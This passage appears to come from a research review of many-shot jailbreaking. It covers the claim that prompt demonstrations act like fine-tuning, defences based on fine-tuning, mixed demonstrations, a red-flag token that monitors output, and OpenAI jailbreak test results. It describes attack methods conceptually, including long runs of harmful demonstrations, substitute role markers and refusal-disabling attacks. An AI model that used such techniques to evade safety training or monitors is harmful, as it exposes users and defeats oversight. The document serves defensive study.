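The philosopher Millière compares in-context learning to "virtual fine-tuning", in which extra demonstrations act like extra training steps. The comparison draws on research into transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Several studies, mostly of small models, suggested that a transformer can do something similar with the demonstrations in a prompt, improving its predictions on them step by step without changing its weights.

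Fine-tuning can undo safety training with very little data. Millière cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions and answers made a model violate its safety rules on more than 99% of new test questions. If demonstrations in a prompt work like fine-tuning, enough of them should have a similar effect, and better safety training would only mean that the prompt has to be longer.

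Millière concludes that it is inherently difficult to make a model resist harmful examples without also making it worse at following legitimate ones, because jailbreaks rely on the same flexibility as ordinary uses.

Later evidence on the comparison with fine-tuning is mixed. Confavreux and colleagues found that demonstrations and fine-tuning left very different activations in the same model, which suggests that the two processes are not closely alike. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) gives some support to Millière. The model's internal representation of the final request drifted away from the region associated with refusal as the number of harmful demonstrations changed. The researchers interpret this drift as an approximate form of fine-tuning.

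The same study also found that adding one fixed demonstration of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt made attacks much less successful, both on open-weight models and on models available through an API. The models remained about as useful. A model's sensitivity to demonstrations can therefore help preserve refusal as well as override it. The result also suggests that demonstrations do not all carry equal weight, since one safe example should otherwise do little against a long series of harmful ones.

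Even if Millière is right about the mechanism, the trade-off does not necessarily follow. A model could keep its general ability to learn from examples and also learn not to let certain examples change its behaviour. Only experiments can show whether training can teach that distinction.

### Training on many-shot prompts

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist many-shot jailbreaks. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, some of which contained 8 to 65 demonstrations of an assistant answering dangerous questions or insulting the user. Each of these ended with a new question and a proper response, and they trained the model only on that final response. They also included ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles to preserve the model's conversational skills and in-context learning.

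Half of the many-shot prompts used the standard markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. The other half used made-up substitutes, because a company that hosts a model can strip the standard markers from a user's text. Ackerman and Panickssery think this variety explains why their training succeeded where earlier training had failed. Without it, the protection did not extend beyond their training data.

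Xhonneux et al. plotted the logarithm of the harmful response's negative log-likelihood against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. A power law appears on such a plot as a straight line whose slope is minus the exponent. The slope is negative if demonstrations make the harmful response more likely and zero if they have no effect. The table gives the slopes after fine-tuning and the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate at the longest prompt length, which was at most 48 demonstrations.

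| Test | Slope after fine-tuning | Appropriate before | Appropriate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, same source as the training data | −0.011 | 56% | 98% |
| Dangerous requests, second source | +0.010 | 71% | 99% |
| Dangerous requests, third source | +0.002 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | +0.001 | 4% | 100% |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave results within three percentage points of these. The improvement on the second and third sources is especially useful evidence because the model was not trained on them.

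Stripping the standard markers also worked without any fine-tuning. Attacks that had to use substitute markers almost never produced a harmful answer to a dangerous request, although they still produced many insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this was partly because such a small model had trouble reading the unfamiliar markers. A larger model might read them easily, which would make the fine-tuning matter more.

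The slopes may be flatter because the training made harmful demonstrations uninformative. In the Bayesian law, a demonstration has no effect if it is equally probable under the forbidden task and the alternative. The fine-tuned model had seen many long runs of bad answers followed by a proper response, so such a run was no longer good evidence that the next answer would be bad too. If so, the training could have worked without removing the model's ability to answer dangerous questions.

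### What the training cost

Ackerman and Panickssery found little sign of the trade-off that Millière predicted. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it refused harmful requests at least as often as before. It averaged 7.73 on a standard test of conversation, compared with 7.85 for the original model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

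In the test of in-context learning, the model saw up to 64 examples of strings of ones and zeros, with a label for each digit and no instructions, and had to work out the labelling rule. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original, but its training data had included other number puzzles specifically to preserve this kind of ability. In a harder test, the model would have to pick up an unusual writing style or a fictional character from examples, which is closer to what it must do to learn from harmful demonstrations.

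Fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Judges who compared responses side by side in long, harmless conversations preferred the original model's. On one varied set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the original in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 22%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of the explanatory style that Meta's training had given it. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied conversations in the training data would reduce the problem.

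Activation steering worked less well. Every version they tried was either too weak to stop the attacks or so strong that it also disrupted normal in-context learning. The trade-off Millière described therefore does arise with some methods, though fine-tuning largely avoided it in this experiment.

### How long a prompt the training withstands

The slope remained negative on one set of dangerous requests, so a long enough prompt should still succeed there. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that harmful answers begin to appear on that set when the average negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1. By extending the fitted line to that level, they estimated that a prompt would need roughly 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens. They described this as four times the model's context window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens.

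That figure for the window is too low. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the 8B model has a context length of 128,000 tokens. The projected failure would use only a quarter of that, so an attacker could easily supply that many tokens.

The projection is uncertain because it goes more than five times beyond the longest prompt tested, and the line is so flat that a small error in the slope would change the number of demonstrations considerably. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might become steeper in longer prompts. They answer that Anil and colleagues saw no such change with hundreds of demonstrations, and that a developer could train on longer attacks if it did happen. This model's larger window makes such training possible and also necessary, because the experiment covered only a small part of the prompt lengths that users can reach.

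The experiment shows that the exponent can change, so Anil and colleagues' result applies to the training they studied and is not a general limit. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test whether the flatter slope would last across the whole context window.

### Harmless demonstrations and harmful requests

The prompts in those experiments contained only harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, added harmless ones, in which an assistant answers an ordinary question. If models learn from demonstrations only that an assistant complies, both kinds should make them more willing to answer a harmful request.

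Dai and Patel tested four open-weight models with up to 128 demonstrations and 1,404 harmful requests. One was the Llama model that Ackerman and Panickssery used, but without their extra training. Demonstrations could be up to 2,000 characters long, so the longest prompts could be several times as long as an 8,192-token context window.

With the number of demonstrations held fixed, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally complied more often when a larger share of them were harmful. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rarely complied whatever the mixture. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist many-shot attacks, though they have no direct evidence of this. GPT-OSS-20B's results show that a model can withstand 128 harmful demonstrations, but not which part of its training was responsible.

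These figures count any response that was not a refusal as compliance, even if the answer was useless.

To estimate the separate effect of harmless demonstrations, Dai and Patel fitted the equation

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

Here p is the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b is the number of harmless ones. Harmless demonstrations make the model more likely to comply if β₂ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

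The coefficient was −0.178 for Llama and −0.201 for Gemma. If the logarithms are natural, adding 32 harmless demonstrations would cut the odds of compliance by about half in both models. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the model's usual role as a helpful and harmless assistant, and that such exchanges might serve as a defence. The coefficient was +0.032 for GPT-OSS-20B, a slight effect in the opposite direction, and −0.012 for OLMo, which was not statistically significant.

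OLMo's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when this pattern appeared. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the coefficient was +0.092, which means 32 harmless demonstrations would raise the odds of compliance by about 38%. At that stage, the model seems to have connected answering harmful requests with being cooperative in general. After DPO, the coefficient was −0.011 and no longer significant, and stayed about the same after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

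The improvement after DPO concerns only the spillover from harmless demonstrations. The finished OLMo model, which had been through DPO, still complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. The comparison also covers only one model, and it cannot separate the effect of DPO itself from the effect of the data OLMo's developers used with it.

A model that has had only supervised fine-tuning might become less safe during a long, friendly and harmless conversation. Developers who test only with harmful demonstrations would miss this.

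### Flagging harmful output

All of this training is meant to make refusal itself more durable. In 2025, Xhonneux and colleagues added a defence that can still work after a refusal has failed. They trained models to produce a special token, called a red flag token, whenever a response was harmful or about to become harmful. The company running the model can watch for this token and block the response before the user sees it.

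The training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities. The first is lower when the model gives the flag a higher probability at each position in a harmful response, up to a randomly chosen point. The second measures how far the model's predictions for the rest of that response, after the flag, differ from the original model's. The third measures the same difference on harmless conversations. Together, they train the model to insert the flag, a single token, and otherwise behave as before.

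Xhonneux and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Llama, Mistral and Phi. They counted an attack as unsuccessful if the model refused or if the probability of the flag rose above 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model. The method stopped nearly all attacks that requested up to 16 responses to the same prompt or supplied the opening words of the model's answer. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

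Attacks that required access to the model's internals were more successful. One of them, which disables a model's ability to refuse, stopped the flag from appearing in Mistral and Phi but not in Llama. This matters less because someone who controls the model can ignore the flag anyway.

The flag could also help when a company lets customers fine-tune its models. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the weight changes that produce the flag in a separate module, then fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples to remove its safety training. Adding the module afterwards restored much of the protection. Lowering the threshold for flagging caught more harmful responses but also flagged more harmless ones.

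The paper's main experiments do not include harmful demonstrations. The closest test placed a harmful request after up to about 2,000 tokens of harmless conversation, and the model's ability to produce the flag did not decline as the conversation got longer. Many-shot prompts can be more than 30 times as long, and their content is very different.

Demonstrations might weaken the flag the same way they weaken refusal. A prompt full of harmful answers without flags is evidence that the next harmful answer won't have one either. But the low threshold gives the method a large margin, since demonstrations would have to push the flag's probability below 0.1% or 1%. The company could also check for the flag while the model processes the demonstrations. A separate filter, of the kind Shumailov and colleagues recommend, would not depend on the model's in-context learning, but it would need extra computation.

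### Tests of a recent commercial model

OpenAI's most recent results suggest that training can make a large commercial model much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two broader kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise the attacks. The other kind uses attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. Astra did better than earlier models on both and was less likely to refuse harmless requests.

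Astra was OpenAI's most capable public model at the time and also its most resistant to these attacks, which counts against a simple version of Millière's trade-off. A weaker version could still be true, since Astra might have been more useful without the robustness training.

If an attacker has 100 tries in the adaptive test, Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Millière made a similar point about repeated attacks, and it is one reason to add other safeguards even when a model refuses very reliably. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in the public product.

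The card's section on jailbreaks does not report a separate many-shot test. Some of the automated attackers may have used demonstrations, but the results don't show how Astra's refusals change as the number of demonstrations grows. The evidence on how training affects this comes from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters and prompts with at most 128 demonstrations.
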